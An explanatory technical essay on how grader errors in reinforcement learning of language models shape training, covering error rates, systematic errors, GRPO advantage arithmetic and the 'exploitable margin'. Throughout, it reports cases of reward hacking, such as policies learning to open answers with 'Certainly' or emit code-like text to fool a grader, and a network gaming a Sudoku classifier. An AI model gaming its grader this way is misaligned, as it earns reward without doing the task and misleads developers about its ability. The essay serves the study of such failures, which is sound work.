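# How often graders err, how much an error pays, whether errors follow a pattern, and whether a policy can learn it

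## Graders, rewards and four different questions about an error

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each one, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a first stage of training on text, to bring answers closer to what people prefer or to improve skill at mathematics or programming, where a program can check the result. The algorithms are the same in both cases, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* points out, and only the source of the score differs.

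The score comes from a *grader* (many researchers write "verifier" instead), which may be a test suite, an answer checker, a human rater or a second model acting as judge. Every grader makes mistakes, and because training follows the score, those mistakes affect what the model learns. People usually describe a grader by its error rate, which leaves out how much reward an error gives, whether the errors follow a pattern, and whether the model can learn the pattern. Two graders with the same error rate can therefore teach a model quite different behavior.

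### How scores change a model

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a question, it assigns a probability to each possible output, and training changes those probabilities in small steps. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic cycle: the policy generates outputs, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights. Many current systems add a comparison step after the scoring and before the adjustment.

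A step then runs like this. The policy samples several complete outputs, or *rollouts*, for the same question; Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, took 32 questions per step and eight rollouts for each. The grader gives every rollout a reward, often just 1 or 0. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in its group and turns the difference into an *advantage*. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, rollout *i* in a group of *G* has the advantage

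$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Finally the optimiser raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Most versions cap how far one step can move the policy, and some add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

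Suppose the grader accepts two rollouts out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +1.62 and each rejected one gets −0.54. If the grader accepts six, each accepted rollout gets +0.54 and each rejected one gets −1.62. A reward of 1 therefore produces a larger advantage on a hard question than on an easy one. Early in training in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the judge models that were easier to fool accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems, where an accepted output had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

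If all eight rollouts get the same score, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) observes that this holds no matter how many of the rollouts were wrong.

So a behaviour becomes more frequent when it scores above the average of its own group. The formula has no term for whether the score was deserved. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

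To learn a behaviour, the policy must also produce it. OpenAI warns customers in its guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve from there, since the method works by sampling many answers and favouring the best. The same limit applies to a flaw in the grader, because a flaw that no rollout hits never produces an advantage for the policy to learn from.

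### Kinds of grader and kinds of mistake

Gupta and Joshi sort automatic graders by what they compare an output with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it matches a reference. Execution-based checkers run the output, for example by testing a program with unit tests. Model-based graders are language models that read the output and judge it. Human raters mostly contribute indirectly. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use it to score outputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that all of these share a weakness, because each reduces what the developers want to something narrower that a machine can compute.

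Rewards can be fractional, so an error in a reward can be small. OpenAI's documentation for a service the company is now retiring lists graders that use string checks, text similarity, scores from a model and Python code. All of them return a grade between 0 and 1, and the documentation recommends partial credit for some tasks.

A *false positive* is a wrong output that earns reward. A *false negative* is a right output that earns no reward because the grader rejects it. Gupta and Joshi give examples of both. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", and some judge models approve a response consisting only of a colon. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software repairs, a determined attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

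Calling an output "wrong" requires a standard, which here is the *oracle reward*, the score that an error-free grader would give. The *grader reward* is the score that the actual grader gives. Training raises the grader reward. Developers care whether the oracle reward rises with it, but in most real training nobody can observe the oracle reward directly. Researchers therefore choose tasks that have a trustworthy check and hide that check from the policy. Lyu and colleagues did this with a rule-based comparison of final answers, which agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses.

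Even then, someone has to choose what the oracle measures. If the developers want valid reasoning, a correct answer with a flawed derivation is a false positive that checking only final answers won't catch.

### The score as truth plus error

For a question $x$ and an output $y$, write the grader's score as

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

where $r^*$ is the oracle reward and $e$ is the error. With rewards of 0 and 1, a false positive has $e = +1$, a false negative has $e = -1$, and everywhere else $e = 0$. The subtraction makes sense only if both rewards use a common scale, a caution that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) attaches to the same quantity.

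The simplest model treats the error $e$ as noise that doesn't depend on the question or the output. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out a toy case in which the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise. Some of the optimisation then selects for favourable noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance, but the true score still rises whenever the proxy does. In their experiments, however, the true score fell past a certain point while the proxy kept rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a theoretical study of the same problem, tentatively suggests that the errors were not independent of quality, so selecting for high error led the policy to outputs that were bad in themselves. The error has to be a function of the question and the output, and the properties below are properties of that function.

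The *error rate* is how often $e$ differs from zero on a stated set of outputs. It has two parts, the false-positive rate $P(e>0 \mid r^*=0)$ and the false-negative rate $P(e<0 \mid r^*=1)$. Researchers often combine them into one number, Youden's J, by subtracting both from one. The set of outputs must be stated because the outputs change as the policy changes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that wrongly accepted answers close enough to the true one. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, even though the grader's rule had not changed.

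The *magnitude* of an error is the size of $e$ when $e$ is not zero. Its effect depends on the rewards other outputs earn. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an output whose reward is below the policy's initial average generally gains no probability, even if that reward is higher than it should be. The proof assumes a simplified policy, a single question and exact gradients, so the result is a useful guide to full-scale training but may not always hold there.

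*Systematicity* concerns what $e$ depends on. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random noise from systematic error. Random noise flips some fraction of the verdicts, and the chance of a flip can depend only on whether the output is correct. A *systematic error* also depends on something else, such as a keyword, a format or the particular question. The property of an output that sets off such an error is its *trigger*. The two error rates stay fixed throughout training under random noise, but they can change under systematic error because the policy may come to produce the trigger more or less often.

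Gupta and Joshi extended this distinction to their 58 studies and found that it explains much of the apparent disagreement among them. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger make performance stall or collapse, while errors tied to particular inputs reduce accuracy gradually or have a bounded effect. The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

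*Learnability* is whether training can make the policy produce the trigger, or avoid it, more often than it did at the start. For example, when Egashira and colleagues had a grader refuse every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to avoid the trigger by replying in Chinese, and then kept improving at arithmetic. A pattern can be unlearnable in practice because the policy never produces it. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 kinds of degenerate answer known to fool judge models, and their untrained policy produced one in only 19 of 174,760 responses. A pattern can also occur often without giving the policy any particular behavior to learn.

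These properties come together in the *exploitable margin*: the expected grader reward of behaviour that relies on an error, minus that of the legitimate behaviour competing with it. If $b$ is the behaviour that relies on the error and $h$ an honest attempt at the task,

$$M = \mathbb{E}_b[r] - \mathbb{E}_h[r] = \big(\mathbb{E}_b[e] - \mathbb{E}_h[e]\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}_h[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_b[r^*]\big)$$

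The first bracket is the extra reward from error, and the second is the task reward that the policy gives up to get it. A large error may leave no margin if the behaviour that earns the extra reward also ruins every correct answer, and a small error may leave some if the behaviour loses no task reward.

### Five graders with the same error rate

In this invented example, a policy answers correctly 60% of the time. Five graders each accept every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each therefore errs on 10% of all outputs, so the error rate alone can't distinguish them.

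Grader (a) passes each wrong answer at random, with one chance in four. Grader (b) accepts any answer on a quarter of the questions and makes no errors on the rest. Grader (c) gives full reward to any output containing a certain phrase, which the policy happens to use in a quarter of its outputs, right or wrong. Grader (d) also rewards wrong answers containing that phrase, but gives them only 0.05. Grader (e) computes a checksum of the output with a secret key and passes a wrong answer whenever the checksum is divisible by four. Like (c), it errs according to a fixed rule about the output, but the policy has no way to steer toward outputs that satisfy the rule.

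| Grader | Current average reward | Behaviour relying on the error | Honest attempt | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) random | 0.70 | 0.25 (always answer wrongly) | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| (b) particular questions | 0.70 | 1.00 (any answer, on those questions) | 1.00 (on those questions) | 0 |
| (c) phrase, full reward | 0.70 | 1.00 (always use the phrase) | 0.60 (without the phrase) | +0.40 |
| (d) phrase, 0.05 | 0.605 | 0.62 (honest attempt plus the phrase) | 0.60 (without the phrase) | +0.02 |
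| (e) trigger out of reach | 0.70 | 0.25 (always answer wrongly) | 0.70 | −0.45 |

Under (a), a policy that always answered wrongly would earn an average reward of 0.25, compared with the current average of 0.70. Training reinforces a wrong answer that passes, but on average three others fail for each one that does, and training discourages those more strongly. Right answers always earn 1.0. Training therefore still favors doing the task correctly, though the signal is weaker than a perfect grader would give.

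Grader (b)'s errors are systematic and earn full reward, but the policy can't learn to exploit them. Every rollout on the affected questions gets a reward of 1, so the rewards don't vary within the group and it drops out of the update. The policy also can't seek out these questions, because it doesn't choose which ones it gets. The developers lose a quarter of their training data, and careless work on those questions goes uncorrected. This would change if the grader had a *specific* wrong answer for those questions, because it would then fail the right answer and pass the wrong one.

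With (c), always using the phrase gets a reward of 1.0. Early in training, a correct answer without the phrase gets the same reward, so correct answers and the phrase both become more common, and only wrong answers without the phrase become less common. But the phrase is much easier to produce than a correct answer. Once it appears in every rollout, all rewards equal 1 and the policy has no further incentive to improve at the task. Egashira and colleagues observed this when their grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model opened its answers with the word, kept reasoning mostly correctly, and stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model began writing code-like text and finishing with an arbitrary number, and its true performance fell to near zero. The margin measures grader reward, so developers cannot tell from it alone how much task performance an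 exploit will destroy.

When the phrase earns only 0.05, as in (d), it is useless as a substitute for an answer, though adding it to an honest attempt still raises expected reward from 0.60 to 0.62. However, GRPO can give this small reward as much weight as a large one. If a question is so hard that seven of eight rollouts earn nothing and the eighth earns 0.05 for the phrase, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.47. A reward of 1 would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which hardly alters this.) Such groups are very rare for a policy that is right 60% of the time on every question, but not on difficult material. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out the division, so a small erroneous reward produces only a small advantage.

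Grader (e) shows that errors can follow a pattern the policy can't exploit. An investigator with the key could predict every one of its errors, but to the policy they look like the errors of grader (a). Egashira and colleagues also tried a systematic false positive that was essentially unexploitable, and the training curve resembled the one under random noise, with learning slowed but not stalled.

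### The claim to test

*Selection pressure* is the tendency of training updates to make one kind of behaviour more frequent at the expense of others. *Targeting the grader* is behaviour aimed at what the grader will score highly, whether or not it serves the task. Judging from the five graders, only the exploitable margin seems to create selection pressure toward targeting the grader. On this view, the rate, magnitude, pattern and learnability of errors affect that pressure only through the margin, so an error with no exploitable margin may waste training or make it noisier but will not train the policy to target the grader.

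The claim could be wrong in two ways. A policy might drift toward the grader even where no error offers a margin, or it might fail to learn an error that offers a clear one. Early evidence suggests that the reward an error earns before training may not determine what happens during training. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, a judge accepted a degenerate pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's outputs overall, but the pattern never became established, so a small margin may have no effect. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. Policies that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not always reach the point of exploiting it in half their rollouts sooner. The order of the questions, the number of rollouts and the learning rate all affected when they reached that point.

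A model that has learned to begin with "Certainly" has acquired one habit that increases its reward, and it could have done so without any general tendency to work out what its grader rewards. Evidence for one half of the claim, that margins produce such habits, is therefore not yet evidence for the other half, that they produce this general tendency.

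## Counting errors: what an error rate predicts and what it hides

The error rate is the easiest of these properties to measure. It takes a sample of outputs, a way to find out which are correct, and a count of how often the grader disagrees. If the errors are random, the error rate predicts quite well whether training will improve or worsen the policy, but less well by how much.

### Estimating the two rates

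The most useful outputs to sample are the policy's own, because those are what the grader will score. They can be inconvenient to use, since a strong policy produces few wrong answers and a weak one few right ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, instead set aside a fifth of their training questions and corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers in the mathematics and adding bugs to the code. On this balanced set, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. But a correct solution with one altered number isn't much like the mistakes a policy makes, so the rate at which the model accepts wrong answers may differ during training.

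Measuring a grader's error rate requires correct verdicts to compare against, and the source of those verdicts can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a check of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems that come with a few tests each. Of a base model's programs, 15.3% passed the original tests but failed a larger test suite. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so treating the larger suite as correct would have roughly doubled the estimated error rate of the original tests.

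Checking every output takes a lot of work, but a random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a small language model re-check a random fraction of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. If the model re-checks a tenth of the rejections and overturns 12, they estimate 120 false negatives in all. They assume that everything the checker accepted was correct, which is reasonable for a strict checker but means the method can't detect false positives.

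An error rate also depends on its denominator. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. That percentage is a share of all rejections, whereas the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that are rejected. Suppose a policy gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a checker rejects 50 of those along with all 100 wrong ones. A third of the checker's rejections are mistakes, but its false-negative rate is under 6%.

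Sampling error can also hide a flaw. Suppose an investigator checks 300 wrong outputs and the grader accepts none of them. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of this is $(1-f)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 1%. So the result is compatible with any rate up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of checks.) A flaw that never appeared in the check could still reward the policy hundreds of times during training. A run with 256 rollouts a step for 500 steps scores 128,000 rollouts, and a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly reward 1,280 of them if every rollout were wrong, or 640 if half were.

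The calculation assumes 300 independent outputs. Eight rollouts for the same question tend to fail together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between failures within these groups, though some of that correlation may come from shared difficulty. With that correlation, 300 outputs in groups of eight carry about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to nearly 5%. Checking one output for each of 300 questions is better.

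Youden's J is one minus the sum of the two error rates, so uncertainty in either rate makes J uncertain too. El Mansouri and colleagues had about 747 right and 747 wrong answers, which by their formula puts the estimate of J within 0.108 of the true value at 95% confidence. For AceMath-7B-RM, with a J of 0.588, that is an error of up to 18%. This is a worst-case bound, and the standard approximation for proportions gives a margin less than half as wide. With either method, noisier graders have a smaller J and so need more checks to reach the same relative precision.

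### Why random errors only rescale the signal

Write $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate, with rewards of 0 and 1. If errors are random, a wrong output has an expected score of $\rho^+$ and a right one has an expected score of $1-\rho^-$. The gap between them is $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, which is J. Both cases fit on one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

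The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward, whose expected value is $\rho^+ + J\,\overline{r^*}$, where $\overline{r^*}$ is the mean oracle reward. The constant $\rho^+$ appears in both terms and cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[r - \bar r] = J\,(r^* - \overline{r^*})$$

This is J times what an error-free grader would have produced. The earlier grader (a), which passed a quarter of wrong answers at random, has a J of 0.75. If a policy is right 60% of the time, this grader scores its right answers 0.30 above the mean and its wrong answers 0.45 below, on average. An error-free grader would score them 0.40 above and 0.60 below.

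GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which noise changes. The multiplier becomes $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the oracle reward and $\tilde\sigma$ is that of the grader reward. In the example, this raises the multiplier from 0.75 to 0.80.

These results describe averages, so a single update can still reward a wrong answer, and such errors cancel only over many updates. The derivation also holds only if errors are random in the sense given earlier. Cai and colleagues state this assumption openly, but real graders can violate it.

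### What the sign of J predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this rescaling into a theory of how training unfolds. They treat each question as a *bandit problem*, the standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The "machines" are the policy's recurring ways of solving the question, some right and some wrong. Let $p$ be the total probability of the wrong ones. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong way, very small updates and learning rate $\eta$, GRPO changes $p$ at the rate

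$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. On this account, a noisy grader with a positive J leads to the same end point as a perfect one, only more slowly. The title refers to this effect of noise on the rate of learning but not on its fate.

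The slowdown can grow as training goes on. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but their equations also show that, late in training, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ when the grader never rejects a right answer, and only in proportion to $1/t$ when it sometimes does. False negatives can therefore make a good policy very slow to gain its last few points of accuracy.

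To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, randomly flipping the unit test verdicts. Each condition had five runs, each with 1,410 steps that made two passes through the data. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
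| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. The claim about the end point remains untested, because every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer runs would show. The last row is also worse than the equation suggests, since a J of −0.1 should do damage slowly. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing policies wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and scored zero whether or not they were heading toward a correct solution, lowering J further.

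The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They connect this to the late-stage rates above, but those rates are better for the grader with no false negatives, which did worse. The factor $J/\tilde\sigma$ explains the result better. When the policy is wrong 87% of the time, a 70% false-positive rate gives undeserved rewards to most of the group, and dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks every advantage. At the starting accuracy, the factor is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. These figures are rough because the formula assumes large groups and the experiment used eight rollouts, but their order matches the results. If the formula is right, random false positives do more harm than random false negatives while accuracy is below 50%, and less once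 it is above.

### How much random flips cost

Other experiments range from almost no damage to collapse. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted the rewards on a fraction of the questions while training with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing rollouts in a group. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions flipped, where J is only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although a J of 0.4 predicts slow learning at worst.

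In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and compared several ways of distributing the same number of errors. They scored the model by the average share of unit tests it passed. When they inverted the results of a whole group at once, the model stayed within one percentage point of the clean score of 0.890 at error rates up to 20%, and lost about two points at 30%. They caution that the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points, because they had only a handful of runs and 90 validation problems. The best score in training fell from 0.900 to 0.817 at a 40% error rate and to 0.599 at 50%.

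Flipping individual rollouts did more harm than applying the same proportion of errors to whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with whole-group errors. For GLM4 9B, the scores were 0.866 and 0.900. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per condition, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was the same for both models.

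J is 0.8 in both conditions, so it can't account for the gap between them. Inverting every reward in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens to a group with probability $p$, the policy takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and the opposite step with probability $p$, which leaves $1-2p$ of the clean step on average. Individual flips can instead change the ranking within a group. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a hard question are wrong. An error-free grader gives them all 0, and inverting the whole group gives them all 1, so the group contributes nothing in either case. But if each rollout has a separate 10% chance of a flip, there is an 81% chance of at least one false pass, and a lone false pass has an advantage of 3.75. These errors have no preferred direction, so their effects eventually average out, but until then they add noise to the policy's updates. Plesner and colleagues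 give the algebra for the whole-group case and leave open how much of the measured gap it explains.

They also varied the two error rates separately, but this can't test Rad and colleagues' finding about false positives. Each type of error affected a whole group at a time, and either type alone made all the group's rewards identical, so there was nothing to compare. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from small effects of a formatting penalty.

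El Mansouri and colleagues flipped individual verdicts while training five small models on mathematics with Dr. GRPO, the variant without division by the standard deviation. With a J of 0.3, accuracy fell by 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest drop, and by 27.4 points for Qwen3-4B. The largest drop was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B with a J of 0.1. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better under heavy noise than under light noise, which suggests that chance differences between runs account for some of the variation.

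### Why the results disagree

Three of these studies include a condition with a J of 0.7, so their disagreement is easy to see. The scores are percentages. For Plesner and colleagues, they are the best scores during training, and for the others, they are the final scores.

| Study | Model and task | Clean | Noisy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues (whole groups) | Qwen3 8B, code | 90.0 | 89.2 | 0.8 |
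| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 52.76 | 51.01 | 1.75 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, code | 20.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 74.33 | 69.40 | 4.93 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 65.69 | 59.84 | 5.85 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 48.93 | 39.70 | 9.23 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 52.24 | 39.49 | 12.75 |

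Part of the explanation is the training budget. Noise slows learning, so a run of fixed length ends with a lower score. Repetition also matters, because random errors cancel better the more often the model meets each problem. Plesner and colleagues had only 374 training problems and drew 48 of them at each step, so in 260 steps the model met each problem about 33 times, with fresh random errors each time. Rad and colleagues' model met each problem twice. The two losses are similar in points but differ as a share of the gain from training. Rad and colleagues' clean run gained only 8 points over the untrained model, so a loss of 2.2 points is more than a quarter of the gain, compared with about a fiftieth for Plesner and colleagues.

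A penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence it measures, can lower the end point itself. The reward pulls the policy toward right answers, and the penalty pulls it back toward the starting model. Random errors multiply the reward's pull by J but don't change the penalty, so the two balance closer to the start. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the end point is then strictly lower with noise than without it. Rad and colleagues derive a similar balance, so their slogan applies only to training without the penalty.

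How much accuracy grading errors take away depends on the KL penalty's weight, $\beta$. In the simplest case, with one question and no division by the standard deviation, the odds of a right answer settle at their starting value times $e^{J/\beta}$. If the policy starts at 20% accuracy and the weight is 0.2, a perfect grader takes it to 97% and a grader with a J of 0.3 takes it to 53%. With a weight of 0.02, both end above 99.9%. The penalty could therefore explain large losses only if it is strong. Rad and Plesner and their colleagues used no KL penalty in their experiments.

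El Mansouri and colleagues also trained without *clipping*, the usual cap on how far a single step can move the policy, which limits the damage from any one false reward. When they restored it in a short test, accuracy under noise rose by about 6 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, so some of the reported drop in accuracy came from training without clipping. El Mansouri and colleagues stress that clipping steadies the updates but doesn't restore the lost signal.

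The model matters at least as much. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a comparison of noisy and accurate rewards across tasks, found that Qwen2.5-7B held up reasonably well on mathematics even with spurious rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B failed to improve. Both models improved under random rewards on some logic tasks that already suited them, and the paper concludes that noise does less harm when the model is already good at the task. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen2.5's gains from noisy or random rewards to data contamination, meaning that the model had seen test problems before training began, and notes that these gains don't transfer to the Llama or OLMo models. On either account, Lv and colleagues' 72% is weaker evidence about the grader than it seems, because training may only have brought out what Qwen2.5 had already learned.

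Similarly, in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the best score at a 50% error rate was 0.599, up from 0.487 before training, even though the test results then carried no information about correctness. The training setup also deducted 0.25 for any response without a properly marked block of code. The random errors did not affect this deduction, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

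J therefore predicts the direction of learning under random noise fairly reliably, although Llama-3.1-8B's collapse is an exception. It predicts the size of the loss poorly.

### What a single rate leaves out

An error rate describes a grader on one set of outputs, and training keeps changing the outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that accepted 32% of wrong outputs from a weak model but 83% from a stronger one. Rates also vary between questions. The same judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of the questions and 49.0% in the hardest, where a policy has most to learn. A check of 300 outputs before training bounds the rate only at that point. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both the false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

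Some popular measures of a grader, such as *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, change with the quality of the policy even when the grader's error rates stay the same. A grader that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones has a precision of 71% when the policy is right a fifth of the time, and 98% when it is right four-fifths of the time. Plesner and colleagues had this problem when they replaced the unit tests with language-model judges. A judge with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion both accepted more than 90% of correct code, but the policy trained with the smaller judge finished at 0.652 and the one trained with the larger judge at 0.869. The smaller judge also had lower precision, but because each policy produced different code, we can't tell from precision how much of the gap was due to the judge.

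A grader with a high average J can also train the policy toward wrong answers on some questions. Suppose a grader is perfect on 80% of questions and inverts every verdict on the rest. Its J is 1 on the first group and −1 on the second, for an average of 0.6. A grader with random errors and a J of 0.6 on every question would slowly improve the policy on all of them, but this one trains it toward wrong answers on a fifth of them. Wrong answer keys have a similar but milder effect. The grader rejects every right answer to such a question, so J is at most zero there, and it is negative whenever the policy sometimes produces the answer in the key.

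Most importantly, an average can hide errors that depend on the output. The earlier graders (a), which erred at random, and (c), which rewarded a phrase, both start with a J of 0.75. Under (a), every wrong answer has the same expected score of 0.25, so subtracting the group mean cancels that constant. Under (c), a wrong answer scores 1 with the phrase and 0 without it, and subtracting the group mean leaves that difference unchanged.

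## Testing whether errors follow a pattern

An investigator can tell systematic errors from random ones by checking whether the grader's error rate on equally correct outputs varies with some other property.

### Comparing outputs of equal correctness

Let $z$ be any property of the question or the output, such as its length or whether it contains a certain word. If errors are random, then

$$P(e \neq 0 \mid r^*, z) = P(e \neq 0 \mid r^*)$$

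Grader errors are systematic if $z$ helps predict them even when we already know whether the output is correct. To test this, we check whether the error rate at any value of $z$ differs from the overall error rate, separately among wrong outputs for false positives and among correct outputs for false negatives.

In an invented example, a policy produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are right and 400 wrong. Half of the outputs end with a short summary, and those are right more often. Graders (f) and (g) both accept every right output and 20% of the wrong ones.

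| | Wrong, with summary | Wrong, no summary | All, with summary | All, no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors by (f) | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 20 (4%) | 60 (12%) |
| Errors by (g) | 40 (40%) | 40 (13%) | 40 (8%) | 40 (8%) |

Grader (f) accepts wrong outputs at the same rate with or without a summary, but (g) is three times as likely to accept a wrong output if it has one. The last two columns are misleading about both graders because they mix right and wrong outputs. More of the outputs without a summary are wrong, so (f) appears to err more often on them, while (g)'s errors appear to follow no pattern.

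The gap for (g) is nearly six standard errors wide, so chance is a poor explanation. Smaller gaps need more care, because an investigator who tests 20 properties at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm. A suspected pattern therefore needs a second test on new outputs, preferably with one output per question.

The test can miss a pattern because it covers only the properties that somebody thought of. It would find no pattern in the errors of the earlier grader (e), which used a checksum with a secret key, for almost any property that an investigator without the key might try. A rule-based checker never errs at random, since the same output always gets the same verdict. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, criticise experiments with random flips on these grounds. But errors that the policy can't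 predict, such as those of grader (e), act much like random ones.

The test also needs correctness verdicts from outside the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers can observe during training is in general not enough to detect the wrong outputs a grader accepts. The reward log records a 1 for every accepted output, whether it is right or wrong.

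Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed the danger of a small pattern in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a small classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids, then used its scores to train a network that completed unfinished ones. Of the classifier's million training examples, 500 were invalid grids labelled as valid, and these were the only examples that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out examples from the same mixture, but it accepted all of 1,000 randomly chosen invalid grids that ended in 7. Soon about 85% of the network's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid at any point in training. A network trained to imitate the classifier's positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right. Splitting the invalid grids by their last digit would have revealed the problem before training, though real annotation errors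 rarely follow such a simple pattern.

### Patterns in the output and patterns in the question

Some patterns in grading errors depend on the output's format, its wording, or how close its answer is to the right one. Others depend on the question, usually because the answer key is wrong. For example, Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, are faulty.

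The distinction matters because the algorithm compares rollouts for the same question. A rewarded phrase can give one rollout an advantage over the others, but a property they all share can't unless it changes which answers earn reward, as a wrong answer key does.

To find patterns in the output, an investigator should compare equally correct outputs for the same question. Otherwise, a phrase that the policy uses mostly in geometry could seem to cause errors that come from faulty answer keys for geometry. To find patterns in the questions, the investigator should compare error rates across questions, again among equally correct outputs. If most rollouts agree on an answer that the key rejects, a person should check the key, although the rollouts may share a mistake.

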